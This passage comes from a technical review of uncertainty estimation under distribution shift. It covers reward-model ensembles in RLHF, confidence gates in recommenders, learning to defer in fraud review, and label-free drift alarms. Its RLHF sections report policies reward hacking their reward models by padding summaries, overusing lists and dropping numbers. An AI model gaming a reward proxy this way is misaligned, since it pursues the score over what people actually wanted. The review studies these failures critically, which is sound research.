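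A larger T5 reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the policy's ordinary output. These are the win rates for the best of 64 Reddit summaries, using 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Rule | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Worst member | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The average single model scored 85.3%. Varying the pretraining raised the win rate by 1.5 to 2.7 points. The plain mean did best in both columns. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models.

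RLHF moved the policy further and showed the limits of ensembles. With 220-million-parameter reward models, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score for Reddit summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model. Under the mean rule, the score fell from −0.39 to −1.31 with a fine-tune ensemble and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble. The pretrain ensemble therefore prevented more than half of the drop seen with a single model.

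The larger T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation of the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after RLHF than the T5 judge's had.

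Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network with 1.3 billion parameters, and this did about as well as three full reward models. A larger reward model again scored the results. Sharing a network also removes the variety in pretraining that helped most in the T5 experiments.

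### Why shared errors survive every rule

Write each member's score as Rᵢ = q + b + eᵢ, where q is the answer's true quality, b is an error that all members share, and eᵢ is the member's own error. The rules then give:

- Mean: q + b + average of the eᵢ
- Worst member: q + b + lowest eᵢ
- Variance penalty: q + b + average of the eᵢ − λ × variance of the eᵢ

None of the three rules reduces the shared error b. The variance doesn't depend on b, so increasing λ won't remove it. Adding members brings the average of the eᵢ closer to its expected value but doesn't change b. Varying the pretraining helps because it turns part of the shared error into individual errors, which the rules can reduce.

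Suppose the portal's policy produces a fourth summary, padded to three times the normal length, and the ensemble members score it 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6. Its mean is 3.5, its worst score is 3.4, and the variance penalty subtracts only 0.002. It scores higher than the other three summaries under every rule, even if the editors would reject it.

Such an error can start as a small but real pattern in the data. If editors slightly preferred longer summaries, one member might learn to add 0.010 points per character and another 0.012. For a summary with 250 extra characters, they add 2.5 and 3.0 points. The variance is 0.06, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.03 points, while the unearned bonus averages 2.75.

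Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. In the conversation data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists, but after RLHF with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. In each case, the individual reward models gave higher scores to the same pattern as the ensemble did.

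Eisenstein and colleagues argued that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. The policy can move to a region where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. A KL penalty limits that movement, but it measures distance from the starting policy, which usually didn't write the answers that people compared. They therefore recommended research on methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data.

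### Disagreement and distance in work from 2025 and 2026

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, followed a similar idea. Their model compares two answers directly, which avoids the problem of the missing zero point. It produces a lead g for one answer and an uncertainty

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a list of features describing the pair, Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights in the model's last layer, and λ is now just a scaling factor. The model then uses g/u as its estimate of the lead. If u is above a threshold, the system sends the pair to a slower language model that reasons before it judges.

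If a familiar pair has λφᵀΣφ = 0.1, then u is 1.05, and a lead of 2 gives a preference probability of 87%. If an unfamiliar pair has λφᵀΣφ = 3, then u is 2, and the same lead gives 73%. A familiar pair with a lead of only 0.1 has a probability of 52%, but its u is still 1.05, so the system doesn't send it to a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge can't do much about a question on which people really disagree.

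The last-layer variance φᵀΣφ separates epistemic uncertainty from noise, but it doesn't distinguish parameter uncertainty from distance to the training data. The last layer's weights are poorly determined in the feature directions where the training data have few examples, so φᵀΣφ measures both. It can also miss an unfamiliar answer if the network gives that answer features similar to those of the training examples.

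With the same number of calls to the stronger judge, sending it the uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy on reward benchmarks than sending it random ones, and improved the trained policy more. The stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was right 78.9% of the time on the hard part of one benchmark, while a leading conventional reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is below chance. These results show that u helps to decide when to use the stronger judge, but random routing is a weak baseline. They don't show whether a separate measure of distance would add anything to ensemble disagreement.

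Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used distance without an ensemble. They trained a reward model to discard features irrelevant to human preferences, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new answer's features to those of the pre-RLHF policy's answers. Reward-hacked answers tended to be far away, so the researchers penalised each answer's distance during training. They also counted the share of answers that were outliers at the 1% level and suggested using it to decide whether to stop the training run early.

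GPT-4 judged that the new reward model improved the policy and that the distance penalty improved it further. This is evidence from outside the reward model that a distance measure can help. But the penalty measures distance from the starting policy's answers, as a KL penalty does, so an answer can count as familiar even if the comparison data contains nothing like it. The experiment also didn't combine the distance penalty with a penalty for parameter uncertainty.

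Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured both quantities. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on human preferences at three levels of conservatism, then trained it further against three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They judged the policy by its share of correct answers on school mathematics problems, a measure independent of the reward models. As conservatism increased, the policy's answers moved closer to the reward models' training data, but average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03, then 2.09. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0, then 145.8.

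If this holds up, distance and disagreement can move in opposite directions, and a gate that used only distance would miss the more dangerous policy. But the evidence is weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three settings would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Its explanation also describes the conservative policy's answers as far from the training data, which contradicts its measurements. The paper uses the two quantities only to analyse the runs, so it can't show that a gate using both would have improved the policy.

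Other recent work separates different things or stops short of training a policy:

- *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian reward models on accuracy and calibration. Model size and the choice of pretrained starting point mattered most, which fits the 2023 results on pretraining. It doesn't test the effect on a policy.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when ensemble members disagree or when human annotators do, so it separates epistemic uncertainty from noise. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in a simple grid world, not a language model.
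- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses one calibrated uncertainty estimate per answer to guide the policy's training. Guarantees for this type of calibration normally assume that new answers resemble the calibration data, and policy training undermines that assumption.

Developers can also train the reward model itself to withstand a shift of a chosen size, but *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows that guarding against too large a shift can lower the model's scores. An ordinary reward model averaged 72.3 on a standard benchmark. A model trained to withstand a small shift (a radius of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 72.9, a difference within the margin of error. The average fell to 61.0 at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4 at the maximum radius.

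No known study directly tests whether keeping parameter uncertainty separate from distance from the preference data produces a better language model. Such a test would compare copies of the same policy trained with a penalty for ensemble disagreement, a penalty for distance, both, or neither. A judge not trained on the same preference data would then rate their answers. Current evidence supports varied ensembles and distance penalties individually, but does not show a gain from combining them.

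Neither measure would detect a change in the editors' preferences, for the same reason that ensemble disagreement misses concept shift. New comparisons would reveal the change, and if they covered the policy's current answers, they could also correct shared errors such as rewarding padding. Coste and colleagues left open whether an ensemble still helps when developers regularly retrain the reward model on such data.

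## Abstention in recommendation and fraud review

A recommender that is unsure about a reader can show her the portal's most popular articles, and a fraud model that is unsure about an application can pass it to an analyst. Both responses assume that the least confident predictions tend to be the worst. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) worked out when this assumption is good enough and tested it on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records.

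### When dropping the least confident cases helps

The gate acts on a prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold, and uses a safe default otherwise. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining predictions if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence in which predictions are more accurate, on average, than all the predictions above it. The condition is that for every a < b:

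accuracy when a ≤ confidence < b is at most accuracy when confidence ≥ b

This follows because the accuracy of everything above a is a weighted average of the accuracy in the band and the accuracy above b. Removing the band therefore lowers the average only if accuracy is higher in the band than above b.

Suppose the news portal makes 200 recommendations with low confidence, 400 with medium and 400 with high. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy of recommendations at that confidence level, and the second is the accuracy of all recommendations at that level or higher.

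| Confidence | Well ranked | High group overrated | Medium group overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% / 74% | 50% / 62% | 60% / 68% |
| Medium | 70% / 80% | 70% / 65% | 50% / 70% |
| High | 90% / 90% | 60% / 60% | 90% / 90% |

In the middle column, the high-confidence group might consist of readers with long click histories, many of whom have recently moved house. Dropping the low-confidence group raises accuracy from 62% to 65%, but dropping the medium-confidence group as well lowers it to 60%. A deployer who raised the confidence threshold in response to complaints would make the page worse.

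In the last column, the medium group is less accurate than the low group, yet accuracy still rises at every step because the high group is accurate enough to offset this. Doku also gives a stricter condition, rank alignment, under which a more confident prediction is never less likely to be right. Rank alignment guarantees a rising curve, but the last column shows that a curve can rise without it.

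Doku suggests checking rank alignment with a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy. This check is weak, since the correlation in the middle column is positive (about 0.03) even though the gate fails.

Like AUROC, the theorem does not depend on the overall level of accuracy. If every group in the well-ranked column lost 40 points, accuracy would still rise from 34% to 40% to 50% as the threshold went up, so the gate would pass the test. To decide whether to keep using the ranker at all, the deployer also needs to know how good the default is.

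### Missing data and missing context

Doku describes the conditions themselves as straightforward and puts more weight on an explanation of when they hold. He writes the outcome for input x at time t as

Y = f(x) + g(x, t) + ε

where f is the stable part, such as a reader's lasting tastes, g is the part that depends on circumstances the model doesn't observe, and ε is noise. Structural uncertainty comes from having too little data to estimate f, as with new users, new items or rare diagnoses. Contextual uncertainty comes from g.

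Structural uncertainty is close to parameter uncertainty, since more data about the new user would reduce it. Contextual uncertainty is broader than regime uncertainty. Doku's examples of g are mood, seasonality and policy changes. A policy change can end a regime. A passing mood is noise if the model has no input that measures it, and a seasonal pattern may be predictable once the date is an input. A deployer who has diagnosed "contextual uncertainty" therefore still doesn't know whether to retrain the model, accept the errors or add an input.

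Doku expects that a gate using the amount of data as its confidence score will work when uncertainty is mostly structural and fail when it is mostly contextual. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, separate from the theorem.

### Film ratings under three shifts

The main test uses MovieLens 100K, a public collection of film ratings. The model describes each user and each film by ten numbers and predicts the rating from them. Doku split the data in three ways: he trained on early ratings and tested on later ones, held out some users entirely, or held out some films entirely. He measured confidence by the number of past ratings of the film when the user was new, the number of past ratings by the user when the film was new, and the smaller of the two for the split by time.

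Root-mean-square error, in rating points, was calculated on the predictions that remained after dropping the least confident. For new users, the error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the share dropped rose from zero to 25%. For new films, it barely changed, from 1.068 to 1.062. For later ratings, it fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with 10% dropped, then rose to 1.035 with 25% dropped. This resembles the middle column of the table above.

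The result for new films is a success only in a narrow sense, because a simpler model that predicted each user's own average rating had a lower error than the gated model at every threshold Doku tried. The simpler model's error was 1.039 on all new films, with none dropped. The rank correlation was also a poor guide to whether the gate worked, since it was higher for later ratings (0.043), where the gate didn't work, than for new films (0.015), where it roughly did.

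Change over time may not have caused the failure on later ratings. When users have a history, their own average predicts their ratings much better than the overall average does, as it did on the new films (an error of 1.039 against 1.123). On the later ratings, users' own averages did slightly worse than the overall average (1.126 against 1.119). People could have changed how they rate films, but it could also be that many of the later users were new. In that case, the split by time mixed missing data with drift.

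### Signals that helped on later ratings, and signals that didn't

Doku compared several other confidence signals on the later ratings. "Predicted error" comes from a small model trained to recognise predictions with large errors. The recency signal uses the time since the user's and the film's last ratings, and how quickly ratings were arriving. The ensemble signal is the standard deviation of predictions from five copies of the rating model with different random seeds. The last column shows how often the error rose as the share of dropped predictions increased from 0% to 25% in five steps.

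| Signal | None dropped | 10% dropped | 25% dropped | Rises in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 |
| Rating counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 |
| Predicted error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 | 1 |
| Recency | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 |
| Counts and recency, logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 | 4 |
| Counts and recency, boosted trees | 1.027 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 3 |

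The number of rises is a crude measure, because it treats a difference of 0.001 the same as a large one. By that measure, counts tied with random choice, but at 25% they were clearly worse. Ensemble disagreement helped most, but reduced the error by only about 2%.

The ensemble's success is consistent with the earlier finding that disagreement doesn't respond to concept shift. The gate can do well here without detecting drift, because it only has to find predictions that are worse than average, and some pairs of users and films are hard to predict in any period. Doku gives a similar explanation, that disagreement tracks difficulty whatever its source.

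The two combined models did worse than random. In the boosted trees, the count of past ratings was the most important input and, according to Doku, outweighed recency. A model trained to predict errors should learn to ignore an input that doesn't help, so the relationship between counts and errors had probably changed by the time of the test, which means the confidence score was also subject to concept shift.

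Updating the thresholds didn't repair the count-based gate. Doku divided the 20,000 later ratings into four blocks and used each block to recalibrate the gate for the next. With 15% dropped, the average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without. The whole difference comes from the first block, where the two versions should have been identical because there was no earlier block to learn from. Recalibration made almost no difference in the other three blocks, as expected, since new thresholds add no information about whose tastes have changed.

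Doku also argues against training a classifier to find "exceptions", the 5% of training predictions with the largest errors. Such a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.624 on later ratings, and by a similar amount for new users and new films. He calls this a clean negative result, but 0.624 is still better than chance, and the "predicted error" signal, which uses nearly the same idea, worked much better as a gate than the counts did.

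### Online shops and hospital records

For three shopping and advertising datasets, Doku sorted browsing sessions into confidence levels and compared the share that ended in a purchase or other conversion:

| Dataset | Sessions | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailRocket | 20,000 | 4.4% | 0.9% | No sessions |
| Criteo | 844,059 | 14.5% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Yoochoose | 150,000 | 11.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

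Doku counts these as evidence that gates work when uncertainty is structural. For Criteo and Yoochoose, though, the "confidence" is the predicted probability of a conversion. The table shows that sessions with a higher predicted probability converted more often, as they would with any useful classifier. It doesn't show that low-confidence predictions were wrong. On Yoochoose, predicting "no purchase" would have been right for 98% of the low-confidence group.

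For RetailRocket, a more elaborate model of what the shopper wanted put 80% of sessions in the high group, so dropping the other 20% raised the purchase rate only from 3.7% to 4.4%. Session length alone produced a similar contrast between levels but put only 30% of sessions in the high group.

In an early test on Criteo with weights set by hand, the low group converted at a higher rate than the medium group (9.3% versus 6.9%). A logistic regression on the same inputs removed this inversion, so a deployer who finds one shouldn't assume that the world has changed.

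The hospital test used 10,000 patient stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways, with a confidence score based on the top pathway's lead and the amount of relevant evidence in the record. It was right for only 34.8% of all stays. Accuracy rose with each increase in the confidence threshold, but the model answered for few stays at the higher thresholds. At 0.6 it answered for 8% of stays and was right on 86.4% of them, and at 0.8 it answered for 3% and was right on 93.0%.

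This test included no deliberate shift. Measures of how much data each record contained explained 2.4% of the variation in confidence, and demographic details explained 0.7%. Doku takes the rising curve as the main evidence that the uncertainty was structural. That reasoning is circular if the curve is also meant to confirm that structural uncertainty produces rising curves. The film ratings are therefore the only real test of the distinction, and they include only one case of change over time, a limit that Doku acknowledges. All the tests used stored data.

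### Learning to defer

When a recommender abstains, it can fall back on a default with almost no effort, whereas a fraud model must pass the case to an analyst, whose time is limited and who also makes mistakes. In rejection learning, the model hands over a case when its confidence is low. Learning to defer also estimates how likely each available person is to be right, and gives the case to whoever is most likely to get it right.

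Suppose the fraud model has a 70% chance of being right about one application and the analyst has a 65% chance. The model should decide that case even though its confidence is low. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about another application, but the analyst specialises in forged addresses and has a 97% chance, that case should go to the analyst despite the model's high confidence.

Fraud departments need more than these probabilities, because missing a fraud costs more than rejecting an honest customer and each analyst can review only so many cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, account for both in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*.

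Shift harms learning to defer because the method compares the classifier with each analyst using estimates learned from old cases. On an unfamiliar application, both the classifier and the models that predict whether each analyst will be right may be overconfident. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) listed changing environments among the problems that deferral methods had failed to address. In fraud, the environment changes partly because fraudsters adapt to whatever the system catches.

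Simpler methods may work better than learned deferral. *Is UQ a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with ordinary uncertainty estimates for clinical use, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and found the uncertainty estimates a promising alternative. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* keeps learned deferral but measures the deferral rule's uncertainty, so the rule can return "either" when it is too uncertain to determine who should decide.

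### Switching policy on unfamiliar applications

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that no single deferral policy is best in a changing environment, and propose using estimated epistemic uncertainty to choose the policy. Pearson (2024) developed two such methods in a Feedzai-supported master's thesis with the same main title. Both estimate how densely the training data surround a new application, much as posterior networks do for images.

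The density-softmax method blends the density into every probability. A density score between 0 and 1 multiplies the classifier's log-odds, so that the prediction moves toward even odds as the application becomes less familiar. For each analyst, the estimate moves toward that analyst's average accuracy in training:

adjusted log-odds = density × estimated log-odds + (1 − density) × average log-odds

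Suppose the classifier's confidence in its answer is 95%, and the analyst has an estimated 60% chance of being right on this application, compared with 80% on average. With a density score of 1, the case stays with the classifier. With a score of 0.2, the classifier's confidence falls to 64% and the analyst's estimated chance of being right rises to 77%, so the case goes to the analyst.

The other method uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers. For each class, fraud and legitimate, it sets a density threshold that most known examples of the class, such as 95%, exceed. A new application's set contains every class whose threshold the application reaches. An application that fits both classes is ambiguous, and one that fits neither gets an empty set, which marks it as unfamiliar.

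When an application's set is empty, the system stops estimating who is best suited to that particular case and gives it to a person, preferring the analyst with the best average record who still has capacity. Applications with at least one class in their set go through ordinary learning to defer. An optimiser assigns cases in batches and sets the density threshold at the same time. If a batch contains more empty sets than expected from the training data, the optimiser gives unfamiliar cases higher priority for the analysts' time.

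The system mostly switches case by case, although Feedzai's researchers call this policy switching. Only the count of empty sets depends on the whole batch, and it changes how the system divides the analysts' time without ever turning the classifier off. The switch depends entirely on the inputs, so it responds to covariate shift but would miss fraudsters who learned to submit applications that look exactly like honest ones. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for time directly, using a model whose hidden state can change.

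### What the switch saved in a fraud test

Pearson tested both methods on one million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones and spanning eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged about 29,000 applications, of which 12% were fraudulent, and the systems then decided who should judge each alert. The systems were trained on months four to seven and tested on month eight.

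Pearson simulated distribution shift by corrupting a fifth of the test applications with random noise in the numbers, random changes to the categories, or both. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer counts as 0.056. Each strategy sent 40% of alerts to five simulated analysts, and the figures are averages of five runs.

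| Scrambling | Conformal switch | Blended density | Learning to defer | Rejection | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Both, low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Both, medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| Both, high | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

With heavy scrambling, the switch cost 18% less than ordinary learning to defer, a saving equal to about one missed fraud per 100 alerts. When only numbers were scrambled, the two were practically equal. Across a wider set of 500 test conditions, the better baseline also depended on the shift. Learning to defer beat rejection about 94% of the time under milder scrambling when analysts could take 40% or 50% of alerts, while rejection did better about 78% of the time under medium and high scrambling. This supports letting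 the deployer change policy.

The simulated analysts may make the switch look better than it would be in practice. Pearson generated each analyst's decision by flipping the true label with some probability. A real analyst would see only the scrambled application. If it were badly corrupted, she might do no better than the classifier, and sending it to her would waste her time.

The comparison also omits a simple baseline, rejecting every flagged application. About 88 of every 100 alerts are legitimate, so this rule would cost about 88 × 0.056, or 4.9, per 100 alerts. If month eight had the usual share of fraud, the rule would have beaten ordinary learning to defer in all five tests and roughly matched or beaten both new methods in most of them. It would have done well because Pearson derived the cost of a wrong rejection from the alert model's threshold, which makes rejection worthwhile for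 any application scored above that threshold. The savings over the other deferral strategies may still hold, but the test doesn't show that a bank using these costs needs any deferral strategy.

### A separate switch or a blended score

Doku's experiments score only the predictions that pass the gate, so there is no penalty for dropping a prediction. Pearson counts every alert against someone's workload and gives each strategy the same amount of analyst time, which is much closer to what a deployer faces.

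Each study also comes close to testing separate estimates against combined ones. Doku compared counts alone, recency alone and two models that combined them. Recency alone did better than either combined model, which is a reason not to put a misleading measure of data quantity into the same score. But he never tried a gate with separate thresholds for counts and recency. Ensemble disagreement, which does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, did better than counts, recency or either combined model.

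The closest comparison in Pearson's test is between the conformal switch, which keeps unfamiliarity as a separate decision, and the density-softmax method, which blends it into one probability. The switch cost 12% less under heavy scrambling, and the two were about equal under light scrambling. Pearson attributes the difference to the hard cutoff, since the classifier may still keep some unfamiliar cases under the blended score. That is plausible, but the systems also used different density estimators and chose analysts for unfamiliar cases differently, and only the switch had extra priority rules for batches with many empty sets. A controlled test would use the same density estimates, analysts and priority rules in both systems, and change only whether unfamiliarity triggers a switch or adjusts the probabilities.

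## What can be detected before outcomes arrive

Pearson's fraud system counts the unfamiliar applications in each batch, and a clinic could count flagged retinal images in the same way. Each count combines scores for single items into a signal about the whole stream, and it is available immediately. Such a signal would be especially useful for a stock ranker, because its outcomes arrive weeks late. But it can only work if the combined scores change when the regime changes.

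### A limit on alarms that use only scores

Sanderink proves a limit on such alarms in the July 2026 preprint about the stock ranker. Suppose that a day's items all come from either the old regime or the new one, and that a fixed formula g computes a score from each item's inputs. The score could be an ensemble's disagreement or, as in Sanderink's case, the output of a second model trained to predict the ranker's errors. The alarm uses only that day's scores.

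Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of new-regime days on which the alarm sounds, and the share of old-regime days on which it stays silent. An alarm that never sounds scores 50%. The bound is

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + d)/2

where d is the total-variation distance between the two regimes' distributions of a day's inputs. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

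Suppose the news portal's houseboat supplement appears on 30% of days in the old regime and 50% of days in the new one, and the articles are otherwise alike. Then d is 0.2, and no alarm based on the articles can exceed 60% accuracy, averaged equally over the two regimes. An alarm that sounds whenever the supplement appears reaches this limit, since it is right on 50% of new-regime days and 70% of old-regime days.

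The proof has two steps. Let A be the set of score lists that trigger the alarm, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be its probabilities in the old and new regimes.

1. Le Cam's lemma: the balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)], or ½[1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)]. The best alarm chooses A to make P₁(A) − P₀(A) as large as possible, and that maximum is the total-variation distance between the two distributions of scores.
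2. Data processing: because g is a fixed formula, every event about the scores is also an event about the inputs that produced them. The distance between the score distributions therefore cannot exceed d, the distance between the input distributions.

If d is 0, the scores have the same distribution in both regimes, so the limit is 50% and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This holds for the mean, median, spread and any other summary, however many items there are. The reader's house purchase is an example.

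Watching the inputs for longer helps only if they have changed. If the supplement appears independently each day, an alarm that counts its appearances over 20 days can reach a balanced accuracy of 82%. The limit is still 50% if the inputs have the same distribution over the whole 20 days.

The central idea is older than the preprint. Gama and colleagues distinguished real drift, a change in P(y | x), from virtual drift, a change in P(x) alone, and explained that detecting real drift generally requires outcomes. According to Sanderink's summary, Hinder and colleagues showed in 2020 that detecting drift without outcomes amounts to testing whether the data depend on time. Sanderink calls the case d = 0 folklore and claims novelty mainly for the extension to small groups of correlated stocks and for the experiments.

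The theorem has three limits of its own:

- The distance d covers the day's inputs jointly. Suppose each of two items is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar. In the old regime they are independent, and in the new one they always match. Neither item's own distribution has changed, yet d is 0.5, and an alarm that sounds whenever they match has a balanced accuracy of 75%. Stocks that start to move together in a crisis could give a similar clue.
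- The formula g has to stay fixed. Sanderink refits the error predictor every month, so the bound applies to each fitted version separately. A refit on outcomes from the new regime can change the scores, but then the outcomes have supplied the information.
- The bound doesn't cover information from elsewhere. A change-of-address form would tell the portal about the house purchase before a single click did.

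### Why correlation defeats pooling

Even when the inputs do change, a pooled score may be too noisy to show it. If N scores each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean = σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The first term shrinks as items are added, but the second approaches ρ. With 84 items and a correlation of 0.2, the mean's standard deviation is about 46% of a single item's, roughly what five independent items would give. With 10,000 independent items, it is 1%.

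The table shows the effect on an alarm when a new regime raises every score by a tenth of its standard deviation, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Items | Correlation | Standard deviation of the mean, relative to one item | AUROC of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0 | 11% | 0.74 |
| 84 | 0.2 | 46% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 45% | 0.56 |

Adding stocks hardly improves detection if the same market forces drive all their scores. Under a near-pure concept shift the signal is also small, because the inputs barely change, and Sanderink calls this combination double suppression. If scores run from 0 to 1, their expected mean cannot move by more than the largest total-variation change in any one stock's input distribution.

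Sanderink also proves that if the inputs do change and the scores are nearly independent, the mean score converges to the regime's true average error as N grows. This requires the error predictor to be right on average in every regime, apart from a constant offset. That is a strong assumption, since a predictor trained on the old regime may not accurately predict the model's error in a new one.

### The image test

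Sanderink tested pooling under good conditions using CIFAR-10-C, which contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by 19 types of distortion at five intensities, for a total of 95 batches. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 93.9% accuracy on clean photographs. A second model predicted the classifier's loss on each image, and Sanderink averaged those predictions over each batch.

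Of the 95 batches, 78 were broken, meaning that their actual average loss was more than twice the loss on clean photographs. Pooling the predicted losses in each batch worked. Their average separated broken batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955 and had a rank correlation of 0.926 with the actual loss. Pooling also worked with a simpler score that measured how unusual the images' features were, which had an AUROC of 0.961 and didn't need a model trained to predict errors.

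For the opposite case, Sanderink kept the clean photographs fixed and randomly permuted their labels 95 times. The actual loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, while the average predicted loss didn't change, and the AUROC was 0.500. As Sanderink acknowledges, this result was certain in advance because the predictor never receives the labels. It therefore illustrates the theorem but adds no evidence for it.

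The first result also comes from an unusually easy setting, because every batch contains the same 10,000 photographs and batches differ only in their distortions. A clinic sees different patients each week. Sanderink notes that the study lacks a test on small batches of independent images, which would help separate the effects of batch size and correlation.

### Pooled scores in the stock data

The stock ranker orders about 84 companies a day on average. Its RankIC for a day is the rank correlation between its scores and the subsequent returns, and Sanderink counts a day as bad if the RankIC is negative. Over 1,865 trading days, the average predicted error identified bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55. The median, 90th percentile and spread of the scores did no better, at 0.48 to 0.52, so the exception for changes in joint behaviour didn't help here. Sanderink's February preprint had already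 reported that pooled scores were unreliable for this purpose.

On the 84 held-out days from January to May 2024, however, the average predicted error had an AUROC of 0.750. Sanderink attributes this to the inputs shifting at the same time as the regime, a case the bound allows. That may be right, but a direct measure of input drift reached only 0.588 on the same days. Each RankIC also covers 20 trading days of returns, so the 84 consecutive days contain only about four non-overlapping periods, and one bad month could account for the whole result.

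The choice of label matters as much as the sample. The 0.55 and 0.750 measure whether the ranking made on a given day went on to work. Sanderink's outcome-based gate, which the next section covers, is normally scored on matured outcomes, those whose 20-day wait is already over. On the matured label, the pooled score gets 0.526 over all days and 0.427 on the held-out days, which is worse than chance. But on the same-day label, signals built from outcomes are near chance over all days too:

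| Signal | All 1,865 days | 84 held-out days |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted error | 0.554 | 0.750 |
| Drift in the inputs | 0.517 | 0.588 |
| Outcome-based gate score | 0.507 | 0.710 |
| Average of past matured RankICs | 0.508 | 0.836 |

The 0.55 for pooled scores and the figure of about 0.72 for the gate are therefore not directly comparable, because they use different labels. Using outcomes is not enough by itself to predict whether today's ranking will work.

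The AUROC may be low partly because many bad days are noise. With 84 independent stocks, a single day's RankIC has a sampling error of about 0.11, while Sanderink reports an average RankIC of 0.064. If the ranker's true skill never changed, chance alone would make the RankIC negative on about 28% of days, compared with the actual share of about 34%. Even a perfect regime detector could not predict most of these days, so the low AUROC doesn't confirm that the market underwent a pure concept shift. Weak scores, correlated stocks and noisy labels would all produce the same figure.

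### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's performance may not suffer even when its inputs drift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) therefore focuses on monitoring deterioration in performance rather than drift.

One approach is to estimate the model's accuracy in the new setting directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs a trained classifier, some labelled data from the original setting and unlabelled data from the new one.

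Suppose the portal has a classifier that sorts articles by topic, and it is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled articles. The engineer picks a threshold, say 0.70, that the classifier's confidence exceeds on exactly 900 of those 1,000 articles. If its confidence exceeds 0.70 on 780 of next month's 1,000 unlabelled articles, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The articles above the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier gets right, as long as the two totals match.

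Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on image and language benchmarks with distorted images, recollected datasets and new subgroups. Sanderink ran ATC on the 95 distorted CIFAR-10 batches, and its estimates were off by 6.1 percentage points on average. Estimates based on the classifier's average confidence were off by 22.6 points, because the network was overconfident.

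Sanderink also measured how well several signals separated accurate batches from inaccurate ones. This is a different target from the broken-batch label, so the figure for predicted loss differs from the earlier 0.955.

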